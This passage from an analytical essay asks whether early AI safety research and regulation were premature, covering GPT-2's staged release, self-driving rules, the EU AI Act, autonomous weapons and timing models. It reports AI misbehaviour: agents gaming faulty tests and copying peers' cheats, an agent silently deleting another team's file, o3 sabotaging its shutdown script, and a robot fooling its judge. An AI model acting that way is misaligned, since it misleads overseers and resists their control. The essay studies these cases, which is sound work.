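The term has also broadened since 2016, so a rate from 2026 covers behavior that the 2016 definition did not. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of Gray Swan's cases, in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. In the 2016 list, that would be a negative side effect, like the broken vase.

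Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used a narrower definition of reward hacking, taken partly from the 2016 list, but still found that it can spread between agents, which the list does not mention. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

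Amodei and colleagues had imagined a single agent finding a loophole in its reward, whereas Vaid's agents were finished models that were no longer learning from rewards and picked up cheating from one another. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but two warnings from an honest agent cut that number to two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. In Gray Swan's tests, the same model cheated 4.1% of the time, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), so a model that never cheats in one setting may still cheat in another.

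Some of the remedies proposed in 2016 are in use. Amodei and colleagues suggested "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that an honest agent would leave alone and that would alert people if an agent exploited them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants similar loopholes in computing tasks so that a program can count the cheats. Without them, someone has to read the transcripts, as reviewers at the US standards institute NIST did to confirm each successful cheat they reported. Trip wires measure cheating but do not prevent it, and Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize them. They also suggested using sandboxes to keep agents away from their own scoring, a safeguard that failed at OpenAI in July 2026.

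### Work that carried over less

The hardest early research to defend is the work on idealised agents, which are perfect reasoners that exist only as mathematics. MIRI did much of this work. In a 2016 submission to the White House, which MIRI reproduces, its researcher Andrew Critch argued against approaching superintelligence with a "try-it-and-see methodology". He wanted a theory that could predict how a superintelligent machine would behave before anyone switched it on.

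In 2015 MIRI researchers and a colleague at Oxford looked for a goal that would make a machine accept being switched off. A machine that expects a lower payoff from being switched off has a reason to block the switch, and one that expects a higher payoff has a reason to press it. They tried adjusting the goal so that the machine would expect the same payoff either way, but then it has no reason to keep the switch working. They reported that none of their proposals met all the requirements. Another MIRI project produced an algorithm that gives sensible probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved. The algorithm is impressive as theory but far too slow to use.

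At the end of 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions it had started in 2017 and had been most excited about. In January 2024, it announced that it would put policy and public communication first because it thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

Work on interruptibility produced a firmer but narrow result. In 2016 researchers at Oxford and DeepMind proved that some reward-learning programs do not learn to avoid interruptions, and showed how to adapt others. The proof concerns what a program learns from being interrupted by people. It does not apply to OpenAI's o3, which sabotaged its shutdown script in a 2025 test, because o3 had already finished training.

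These disappointments fit Littman's view, but they would also fit a very hard problem or a poor approach. To show that research came too early, one needs some sign that the same work went better later, as it seems to have done in Christiano's case. After the backflips he wanted to try more ambitious methods, such as having two AI models debate a question in front of a human judge, or breaking a hard question into easy ones. He expected them to start working with fairly small language models and was "off by about 2 orders of magnitude", a factor of roughly 100. Most of this follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3 but seemed to start working with later models. Christiano conceded that the most compelling argument against his early work was that one could have "just waited" and spent the time on something that suited small models.

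### Techniques, problems and people

Early research can pay off through techniques that people later use, problems it correctly identifies, and the people it trains. Among techniques, learning from human preferences has the strongest evidence, because published papers trace it from simulated robots to a product, and Christiano and Leike worked on both the 2017 and the 2022 versions. The papers do not show how much later the technique would have arrived without the early research. *Direct Preference Optimization* describes such work as combining two research traditions, one on training language models with reinforcement learning and one on learning from human preferences. Christiano thought someone would have combined them eventually.

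Reward hacking is the best example of a correctly identified problem, since it appeared in systems that the people who named it had never seen. The rest of the 2016 list has also remained in use. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) used the list to introduce the risks of accidents, although lists can also stay in use because people copy them. The same book added a newer list that covers monitoring and the security of the surrounding systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the original five problems with real cases, looking for aspects that such lists do not adequately cover.

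Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, joined OpenAI and came to run its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, the first two names on the 2016 list, went on to co-found Anthropic. Jan Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Early safety work clearly brought these people together, but they might have reached similar positions without it. Amodei also helped to build GPT-3, and Tom Brown, who worked on the backflips, was the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Christiano thought the strongest argument that the early work did harm was that people concerned about safety had helped to train language models.

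These cases don't give a reliable success rate. They can be traced because something came of them or because an organisation was candid about its failure, and most abandoned projects leave no such record. A fairer test would start from a list drawn up before the results were known, such as the seven responses to the risk from general AI that Sotala and Yampolskiy picked as most promising in 2014.

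Four of the survey's seven proposals are in use in some form. There is some regulation of AI. Developers confine AI agents in sandboxes, though these don't always contain them. The first chat assistants resembled the survey's "oracles", systems that only answer questions, until developers gave them tools. Developers also train models on human preferences, which is a limited kind of value learning. The other three proposals were merging people with machines, building weaknesses into a machine's motivation, and copying the architecture of the human mind. None of these has visibly helped make AI safer.

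The count of four out of seven could fall to zero under a stricter standard, because no one has shown that any of the seven would control a system much more capable than people. Research can be worth funding even if its success rate is low, since one method that most large developers adopt can make up for many that nobody uses.

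## Rules and release limits called premature: four cases

Premature research wastes some money and a few people's time. A rule or a limit on publication also burdens people who never agreed to it, so critics had better grounds for objecting to those measures than to research grants. Enough time has passed to compare the objections to four such measures with what happened.

### The staged release of GPT-2

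On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published a version with 117 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing.

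OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-2 wrote a reasonable passage only about half the time, even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water.

Many researchers thought the alarm was premature given what the model could do. LeCun joked on Twitter that every new human being could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Others accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, or complained that outsiders could not check claims about a model they could not run. Some pointed out that society had survived Photoshop. In The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, responding that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

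OpenAI had claimed less than its critics assumed. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that AI researchers would eventually need shared norms on publication, as researchers in biotechnology and computer security already did. It also admitted that other groups could reproduce the model, so holding it back would only allow more time for discussion.

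In May OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and gave the larger versions to selected partners. It judged that the new version was riskier than the first but that many groups could already build something similar. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded from the process that staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating. According to the newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI reported in August that it had found no malicious use of the published versions and knew of five other groups that had reproduced the complete model. It also reported that its partners had found that GPT-2's text could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very hard to detect.

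That same month two recent graduates of Brown University published their own full-size copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original on 5 November and said it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The copy shows how long a limit of this kind can protect anyone. Let *h* be the time a developer holds a model back, and *r* the time until somebody else publishes an equivalent. The protection lasts for

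min(*h*, *r*).

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for about 38 weeks, but a copy made by others was available after about 27, so withholding the original for the last 11 weeks achieved very little. Those 11 weeks did provide a rough test of the fears about releasing it, because anyone could download the copy and no wave of fake news followed.

The critics were right about the danger of this particular model. The uses OpenAI had listed did appear, but later and with better models. In May 2024 the company reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that were using its models to write posts and comments. It said none of them seemed to have gained much of an audience that way.

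Developers continued to limit access to later models. OpenAI never published GPT-3 for download but let customers use it on the company's own servers, where it could cut off anyone who misused it. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, gave its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Two months later it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

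People again suspected hype. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. The 2026 decision therefore rested on a capability that outsiders could partly check, whereas in 2019 OpenAI had mostly listed things that might go wrong.

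Some of the same people decided to restrict both GPT-2 and Mythos. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark signed the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. They might have restricted Mythos even without the GPT-2 experience, since computer security researchers had been delaying the publication of software flaws for decades.

A safety measure that a model turns out not to need can still be useful practice, provided it causes little disruption and people know it is practice. Withholding GPT-2 met the first condition, because outside researchers only had to wait nine months for the model. It did less well on the second. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, but it opened the announcement with its "concerns about malicious applications", and newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, a false alarm that makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

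### A test driver in every car

California's rules on testing self-driving cars took effect in September 2014. Companies needed a permit, $5 million of insurance and a trained driver in the seat who could take over at once. Google had recently shown a small prototype without a steering wheel or pedals, and had to add them before testing it on public roads.

Weaver, the lawyer who wanted early AI laws, called this a "wonderfully swift governmental response". Gurkaynak and colleagues quoted the phrase with disapproval because the cars were not yet on the market. They preferred Tennessee's law, which had forbidden towns and counties to ban such cars. But testing happens before sale, and these cars were tested among pedestrians and drivers who had not volunteered. Their absence from the market therefore justified delaying only the rules on sales, not those on testing.

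In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars were not legally autonomous because a person had to supervise them. California cancelled the registration of 16 cars, and Uber took its fleet to Arizona, which required no special permit. Governor Ducey welcomed the company and mocked California's bureaucracy. The following summer he questioned Musk's call for early regulation.

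On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that it had not been designed to account for people crossing outside marked crossings. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for when its own software was driving. It had also cut the crew from two people to one, and the remaining operator was looking at a phone. The investigators put most of the blame on the operator, but they also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash.

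This case does not clearly show that California's rules were better, because the car had a test driver, and California would have allowed the same car and driver if Uber had held a permit. People who have to watch a machine that is nearly always right soon stop watching, and requiring someone in the seat does not solve that problem. The permit was the more useful part of California's system. Companies had to train their drivers and report collisions to keep it, and officials could revoke it.

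In April 2018 California began to accept applications to test cars without a driver, and in August 2023 it allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Officials said the car was unsafe and that the company had not at first shown them the whole recording. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up the taxi business at the end of 2024, while Waymo kept its permits and expanded.

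The critics' best argument is that delay leads to more deaths if driverless cars turn out to be safer, as Waymo's now appear to be where they operate. Waymo began testing some cars without a driver in Arizona in autumn 2017 and received California's first permit to do so in October 2018. This suggests that California's rule delayed driverless testing there by roughly a year. The rule did little harm in the three years before the Arizona tests, because no company could have safely tested without a driver. It did not drive the industry away either, since about 60 companies held California test permits by 2019.

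Weaver's side's view on timing held up better than the Istanbul lawyers' view. California wrote its rule for the cars of 2014 and changed it when better ones arrived, and officials could base the changes on the years of testing in between. Some of the state's mistakes were in acting too slowly. For example, the law that lets Californian police report a traffic offence by a car with no driver took effect only in July 2026.

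### Electronic persons and the AI Act

European lawmakers started early but twice prepared for the wrong kind of machine. Gurkaynak and colleagues describe RoboLaw, a project the European Commission funded from 2012, whose guidelines covered care robots, surgical robots, driverless cars and humanoids. In February 2017 the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 to ask the Commission, which drafts EU law, to propose rules on who pays when a robot does damage. It also asked the Commission to study options including a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" that would make good any damage they caused.

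In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics replied in an open letter that the idea overestimated what robots could do and relied too much on science fiction. They denied that damage would be impossible to trace to anyone without it. Some feared that manufacturers would use the status to escape liability. They did ask the EU for rules to protect users' health and safety, and were not opposed to early law in general.

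The Parliament sided with the experts in October 2020, when it declared that AI systems did not need legal personality, and courts seem to have managed without it since. Settling who pays took longer. The Commission proposed a law on liability for AI in 2022 and dropped it in 2025. A revised law on defective products, which now counts software as a product, applies from 9 December 2026, almost ten years after the 2017 resolution.

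In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. Language models did not fit this scheme because they have no fixed use. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), the Council (the EU's member governments) and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini.

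EU governments began discussing general-purpose systems in late 2021 and included them in their joint position on the law in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out. In June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies such as Renault, Siemens and Heineken warned that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the models with codes of conduct. Negotiators agreed on a compromise in December, and the EU published the law on 12 July 2024.

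Companies that follow official technical standards can presume that they comply with the law, but those standards were delayed. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a postponement that November. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) records that the Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval at the end of that month.

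| Part of the law | In the 2021 draft? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Yes, though the list changed | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | No | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Ban on apps that undress people in photos and on AI-made child abuse images | No | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | Yes | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Yes | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

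The EU case is the strongest evidence for the view that early rules aim at the wrong object. European institutions studied robots between 2012 and 2017, but the most important AI product of the next decade was a chatbot. The 2021 draft of the AI Act was closer, but if the EU had passed it quickly and unchanged, the law would have had almost no rules for the companies building the most capable systems. The requirements the Commission designed first will apply last, more than six years after it proposed them. Meanwhile, companies have spent money preparing for deadlines that moved and standards that hadn't been written. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

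The postponement also hasn't settled whether the original requirements are sensible. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the law regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real". If that is correct, the EU has put off a badly designed rule without improving it, and anyone who said in 2021 that the Commission did not yet understand what it was regulating was largely right.

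The reply is that legislators changed the law's aim before it passed. They could do so because they already had a draft, a vocabulary and committees that knew the subject. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to publication. If the Commission had instead proposed a law the day after ChatGPT's release, the same pace would have led to publication around March 2026, about 20 months later than the actual date. A shorter law on general-purpose models alone might have gone faster, but the calculation also leaves out the year or more that the Commission usually spends preparing a proposal.

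The draft overlooked a technology that already existed. GPT-3 had been in use for ten months when the Commission published the draft, and researchers had been describing such models in public since 2018. Waiting helps lawmakers only if they use the time to look at what laboratories are doing. Most experts surveyed in those years were no quicker to see how much language models would change.

Some of the law addressed the right problems from the start. A program that rejects job applicants unfairly does harm whether or not chatbots exist. For general-purpose models, legislators set a threshold that the Commission may change. A model counts as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold measures computing effort and only loosely tracks danger, but it is more definite than the one the Istanbul lawyers proposed.

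The record is mixed. The experts of 2018 were right to stop electronic personhood, mainly because it was a bad idea and still is. The people who called the AI Act premature were right about its requirements for high-risk systems, at least in that nobody was ready to apply them on the promised date. But the early start helped with general-purpose models. Europe had binding rules for them in August 2025 because legislators had already begun work on the Act for other purposes.

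### Autonomous weapons

The oldest of the four disputes is over weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. States first debated them at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013. A year later they began talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. Campaigners wanted a new treaty to ban weapons without meaningful human control. Lawfare counted 22 countries in favour of a ban in November 2017. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of 97 states, counted 30 by August 2020. Stop Killer Robots (2020) listed eight countries that firmly opposed negotiating a treaty: Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

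Several opponents said it was too early. The table separates reasons that later events could remove from reasons that would apply at any time. Most entries come from Human Rights Watch's survey. The Russian ones come from Defense One (2017) and the Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021).

| State | Date | Reason | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
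| Turkey | April 2016 | Such weapons "do not exist" and the issue is hypothetical | The appearance of such a weapon |
| Russia | November 2017 | There are no working samples | The same |
| South Korea | April 2018 | States need a better common understanding first | Agreement on what the weapons are |
| United States | August 2019 | Existing law is adequate, and the weapons could have humanitarian benefits | Nothing that depends on the date |
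| Russia | September 2021 | Existing law is sufficient, and haste could hinder technology | Nothing that depends on the date |

The claim that autonomous weapons did not exist depended partly on how they were defined. Israel's Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on radar stations that match its programming, without an operator choosing the particular station. In *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), the Russian Federation complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", because no such weapons were operating. It also asked that existing highly autonomous systems not count, and refused to discuss drones at all. Under those terms, no working example could ever be found, because each new weapon would count as an existing system as soon as an army used it.

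Sweden made a more careful forecast in 2014, saying that it could not foresee, in the near future, a weapon that operated "without any human control or oversight". The forecast held for at least several years. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that could attack without a data link to its operator. Turkey had called such weapons hypothetical five years earlier. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in that way, and the manufacturer said that an operator always picks the target. In Ukraine both sides now use drones that keep following a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot.

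As the weapons came closer to existing, opponents of a treaty stopped arguing that there were none yet, though they still called rules premature. In 2021 Russia called it "premature to hold discussions to negotiate rules of conduct", and it used the word again in a later submission. Calling a treaty premature implies that a later date would be acceptable, but neither Russia nor the United States has named one. Both maintain that existing law is enough, which would make a treaty unnecessary rather than premature, and that objection needs different evidence.

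Human Rights Watch (2021) pointed out that the states calling new law premature, above all Israel, Russia and the United States, were investing heavily in military AI, so they had an obvious interest in waiting. Their argument about benefits still deserves an answer. Russia argued that machines could reduce mistakes caused by an operator's stress or emotions, and Australia made a similar point about avoiding civilian casualties. If more accurate weapons do spare civilians, an early ban could lead to more deaths, as could an early ban on driverless cars.

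Campaigners mostly spoke of *fully* autonomous weapons, and a 2016 ban on machines that nobody supervises could also have left out the drones used in Ukraine. A person usually picks the target for these drones, and software finishes the attack. This objection to an early treaty is much weaker against a rule requiring meaningful human control, which could also cover partly autonomous weapons.

States have already banned one weapon before any army had used it in war. In 1995, under the same convention, they prohibited lasers designed to blind people. Unlike autonomous weapons, though, blinding lasers were easy to define and not much wanted by the great powers.

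Decisions under the convention need consensus, so one state can block a treaty. The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva for a review conference in November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, by the campaigners' count, 98 states by then supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, Russia raised procedural objections, and the conference did not open treaty negotiations. It gave a group of experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text, and postponed the decision on whether that text will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which works to uphold the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

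If the experts finish on time, the talks will have lasted more than 14 years without producing a rule, and states would still have to ratify any rule that followed. The people who wanted to start in 2014 were right about the lead time. Their opponents were right that little of the technology was on the battlefield then, but wrong to conclude that talks were premature, because states could have given up such weapons most easily before their armies depended on them. It is less certain that states would ever have reached an agreement. Campaigners can negotiate a treaty outside the UN convention, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Russia have joined neither of those treaties.

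### The missing comparison

Nobody can test what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-2 openly from the first day in 2019, or if a treaty from 2016 had been in force during the war in Ukraine. The Brown graduates' copy comes close to a test of open release, but it was public for only 11 weeks before OpenAI published the original, and serious misuse of a new tool may take longer than that to develop or detect.

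Arizona and California make a poor natural experiment, even though they are neighbouring states that had similar cars and different rules. Uber went to Arizona because the rules were looser, so the companies most likely to skimp on safety may have gathered there. One death is also too few to support a comparison. If the operator had looked up two seconds earlier, Arizona's approach would have seemed a success in 2018, with the same oversight.

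All four cases are also famous, and rules usually become famous by causing controversy. The selection therefore leaves out safety standards that everyone accepted and bills that died in committee without being missed. Both the benefits and the costs of rules are hard to see. A precaution that works looks unnecessary because the accident it prevented never happened, and a rule that stops a useful product before launch leaves no customers to complain.

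## Whether "far away" implies "wait": the theory of timing

We cannot observe what would have happened under a different law in 2016, so we cannot judge from outcomes alone whether waiting was good advice. But we can check the reasoning behind it. Many of those who advised waiting believed that dangerous AI was decades away, and a small body of theory, some of it much older than the dispute, addresses whether such a belief justifies waiting.

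### Collingridge's dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He wrote in 1980 that people know too little about a young technology's harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

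The first half of the dilemma seems to be a reason to wait and the second a reason to hurry. Collingridge himself advised favouring decisions that are cheap to reverse. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to choose those with low fixed costs. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. By those criteria, AI has become harder to steer. In 2014 a research group could train a leading image classifier on a few graphics cards, whereas developers now build data centres that cost billions.

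*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the record since 1980 is better than the dilemma suggests. Regulators have mostly coped when a new technology did harm in a familiar way, as when a new factory process emits known chemicals. They have also coped with airliners and nuclear reactors. A relatively small number of competent organisations run these, and engineers can protect them with several layers of safeguards.

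The article finds that regulators struggle with new mechanisms of harm, with harms that depend on how people respond to an invention, and with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI has all three problems. A program that screens job applicants is easier to regulate, since unfair hiring is an old harm with laws against it. The article's encouraging finding that rules can safely lag behind and catch up later holds only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

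### Which work to do first

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked how people should spread their efforts over time when a danger is decades away. His reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

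He set four considerations against this. Correcting a wrong course helps more the sooner it happens. Training is also more useful early, because people can then use the skill for longer. Some work leads other people to do more work, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research has to be done in stages, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, so extra people at the end can't make up for a late start. He was least certain about this point, because the business examples he knew of involved lead times of a couple of years at most.

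Ord concluded that for about a decade people should focus on setting directions, training and recruiting, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for research that would show whether a risk was credible or draw academics into the field. He treated the distance of the risk as a reason to do different work rather than to wait. His schedule assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, so if it were closer, the research on specific risks should start sooner.

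Christiano's backflip experiments three years later were the sort of specific research that Ord expected to be worth little, but they proved useful within five years. They also brought people into the field, which Ord would have counted in their favour.

### No fire alarm

Anyone who plans to switch to direct work later needs to know when to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would settle this for everyone. The title alludes to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

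Yudkowsky thought the students who were with others didn't report the smoke because they were afraid of looking foolish. An alarm removes that fear, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does, even though most alarms are false and visible smoke is a more reliable sign that something is burning. He expected plenty of evidence that advanced AI was coming, but no signal that would let people act on it without fear of looking foolish.

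One reason is that when a machine first does something impressive, it can be hard to tell whether AI has advanced or the task was easier than people thought. The first tasks machines master will tend to be ones whose difficulty people had overestimated, as happened with chess.

Yudkowsky also thought that experts' sense of how far away a breakthrough is was a poor guide, because not knowing how to do something feels much the same two years before as fifty years before. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he ran one. Yudkowsky chose these striking cases to make his point, and he admits that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. The cases show that a confident expert can be badly wrong, but not how often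 this happens.

His best evidence comes from a conference where a panel of famous AI researchers had been agreeing that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered: unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Etzioni later tried on Alexa. Both forecasts seem to have held, the second only narrowly, since a model reached about 90% in 2019. So at least two panellists could forecast two years ahead, but the panel's initial silence suggests that they had not based "very far off" on forecasts of this kind.

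A reader points out in a comment under the essay that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. They suggest choosing some advance in AI, even a fairly arbitrary one, and training people to respond to it.

### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson expects people to see problems in time. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he gave two general reasons for postponing most AI safety work: people will know more later, and resources they save now will pay for more work then. He also said that engineers anticipate failures by asking what happens to a particular design if a pipe bursts or a strut breaks, which they can't do with an abstract idea. He compared building a research field far in advance to asking people in the year 1000 to found one on nuclear war.

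Hanson thought that between ten and a hundred people should think about AI risk and tell everyone else when to start working on it. He worried more about the many thousands of enthusiasts who talk about it in public. He said that space colonisation enthusiasts have been saying "now" for 50 years, and people may not believe them when the time really comes. This is a good reason to avoid publicising predictions with dates, but it does not count against quiet research.

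Whether to wait depends mainly on what Hanson calls lumpiness, meaning how far progress comes in a few big jumps instead of many small steps. Suppose general AI is two centuries away on average. If one breakthrough could bring it at any time, there is a one in 200 chance of it every year, and Hanson agreed that this would be high enough to justify doing something now. If it needs many small improvements, it will arrive close to the average date, and the chance of it arriving next year is almost zero. Hanson thought AI would need many small improvements, because most innovation consists of small steps and he saw no sign that AI was different.

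He returned to the question in June 2022, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. He described a future with many competing suppliers. In that future, he argued, a taxi firm would soon notice if its scheduling system stopped sending cars to passengers, and would replace it, while liability insurance would cover harm to bystanders. He asked why early work on control is especially valuable if progress is not unusually lumpy.

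An earlier forum post, *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, had given Hanson several reasons for urgency that do not depend on a sudden jump. One is that property rights may not survive a large gap in ability between people and machines, even if many machines share the advantage. Competition among AI systems would then restrain each of them without protecting people.

Others, like LeCun, hope that small failures will teach engineers what they need to know. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the researcher Rohin Shah, who expects AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they fail catastrophically. Similarly, the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* notes that nobody could deploy AI doctors without first solving limited versions of the safety problem, but leaves open whether those solutions would carry over to general AI.

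The simplest answer to Hanson's question is lead time. If a safety measure takes 15 years to develop, work on it has to start 15 years before it is needed, however gradual progress is. His advice is sound if safety work goes quickly once a design exists, as he assumed it would.

### When a delay matters

A simple model brings these arguments together. Suppose a measure takes *L* years to prepare, and people must decide whether to start now or in *D* years. (Earlier, *D* was the time people lose in recognising a sign, but here it covers any postponement.) The delay matters only if the danger arrives between *L* and *L* + *D* years from now, because before then the measure would be late even if people started now, and after then it would be ready even if they waited.

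Let *p* be the chance that it does, *H* the harm, and *r* the share of the harm that a ready measure averts. Early work costs *C*, and *w* is the chance that it goes to waste, perhaps because the danger takes another form. Starting now is better if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *w* × *C*.

The right-hand side counts only wasted work, because someone would have to pay for the useful work sooner or later.

Suppose a hypothetical measure takes *L* = 8 years to develop, and work can start either at the end of 2026 or *D* = 5 years later. It would then be ready at the end of 2034 or the end of 2039. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the danger arrives between those dates and causes 1,000 units of harm, a fifth of which the measure would avert if it were ready. There is a 60% chance that early work, costing 8 units, is wasted. The expected gain from starting in 2026 is 0.05 × 200 = 10 units and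 the expected waste is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 units, so starting in 2026 is better. If the chance of the danger arriving between those dates is only 2%, the expected gain falls to 4 units and waiting is better. The break-even chance is 2.4%.

The formula does not use the average date of arrival. General AI is two centuries away on average in both of Hanson's scenarios. Under the jumpy scenario, with a one in 200 chance every year, the chance of arrival in this five-year window is about 2.4%, almost exactly the break-even point. Under the smooth scenario, it is close to zero, so the measure can wait.

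The researchers surveyed in 2016 put the chance of machines that can do every task at 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2061. A straight line between those points gives about 5.5% for a five-year window. So people who thought general AI was probably decades away could still have had good reason to start an eight-year measure at once. But many of them doubted that it would be dangerous. If the arrival of such machines had only a one-in-three chance of causing the harm, *p* would drop below 2% and waiting would be the better choice.

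The harm from a delay also depends on how long the measure takes. For a measure that takes one year, a five-year delay is harmful only if the danger arrives between one and six years from now. If the danger is probably far off, it is unlikely to arrive in that period, but it may arrive between 20 and 25 years from now, when the same delay would matter for a 20-year research programme. Distance is therefore a better reason to postpone quick measures than slow ones. But if the danger will almost certainly come within eight years, there is little point in starting an eight-year measure, and people should look for a faster one. MIRI made a change of this kind in 2024, when it put policy ahead of technical research.

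### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out what people learn by waiting. If early work is worth a tenth as much as later work, as Ord thought plausible for specific research, the expected gain in the 5% case drops from 10 units to 1, and waiting is clearly better. But people can learn some things only by trying. OpenAI, for example, learned that a robot hand could fool a human judge by training one on human judgements.

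Hanson's point about saving resources makes less difference. At a real return of 3% a year, 8 units grow by about 1.3 in five years. That raises the cost of starting now from 4.8 to 6.1, which is still below 10.

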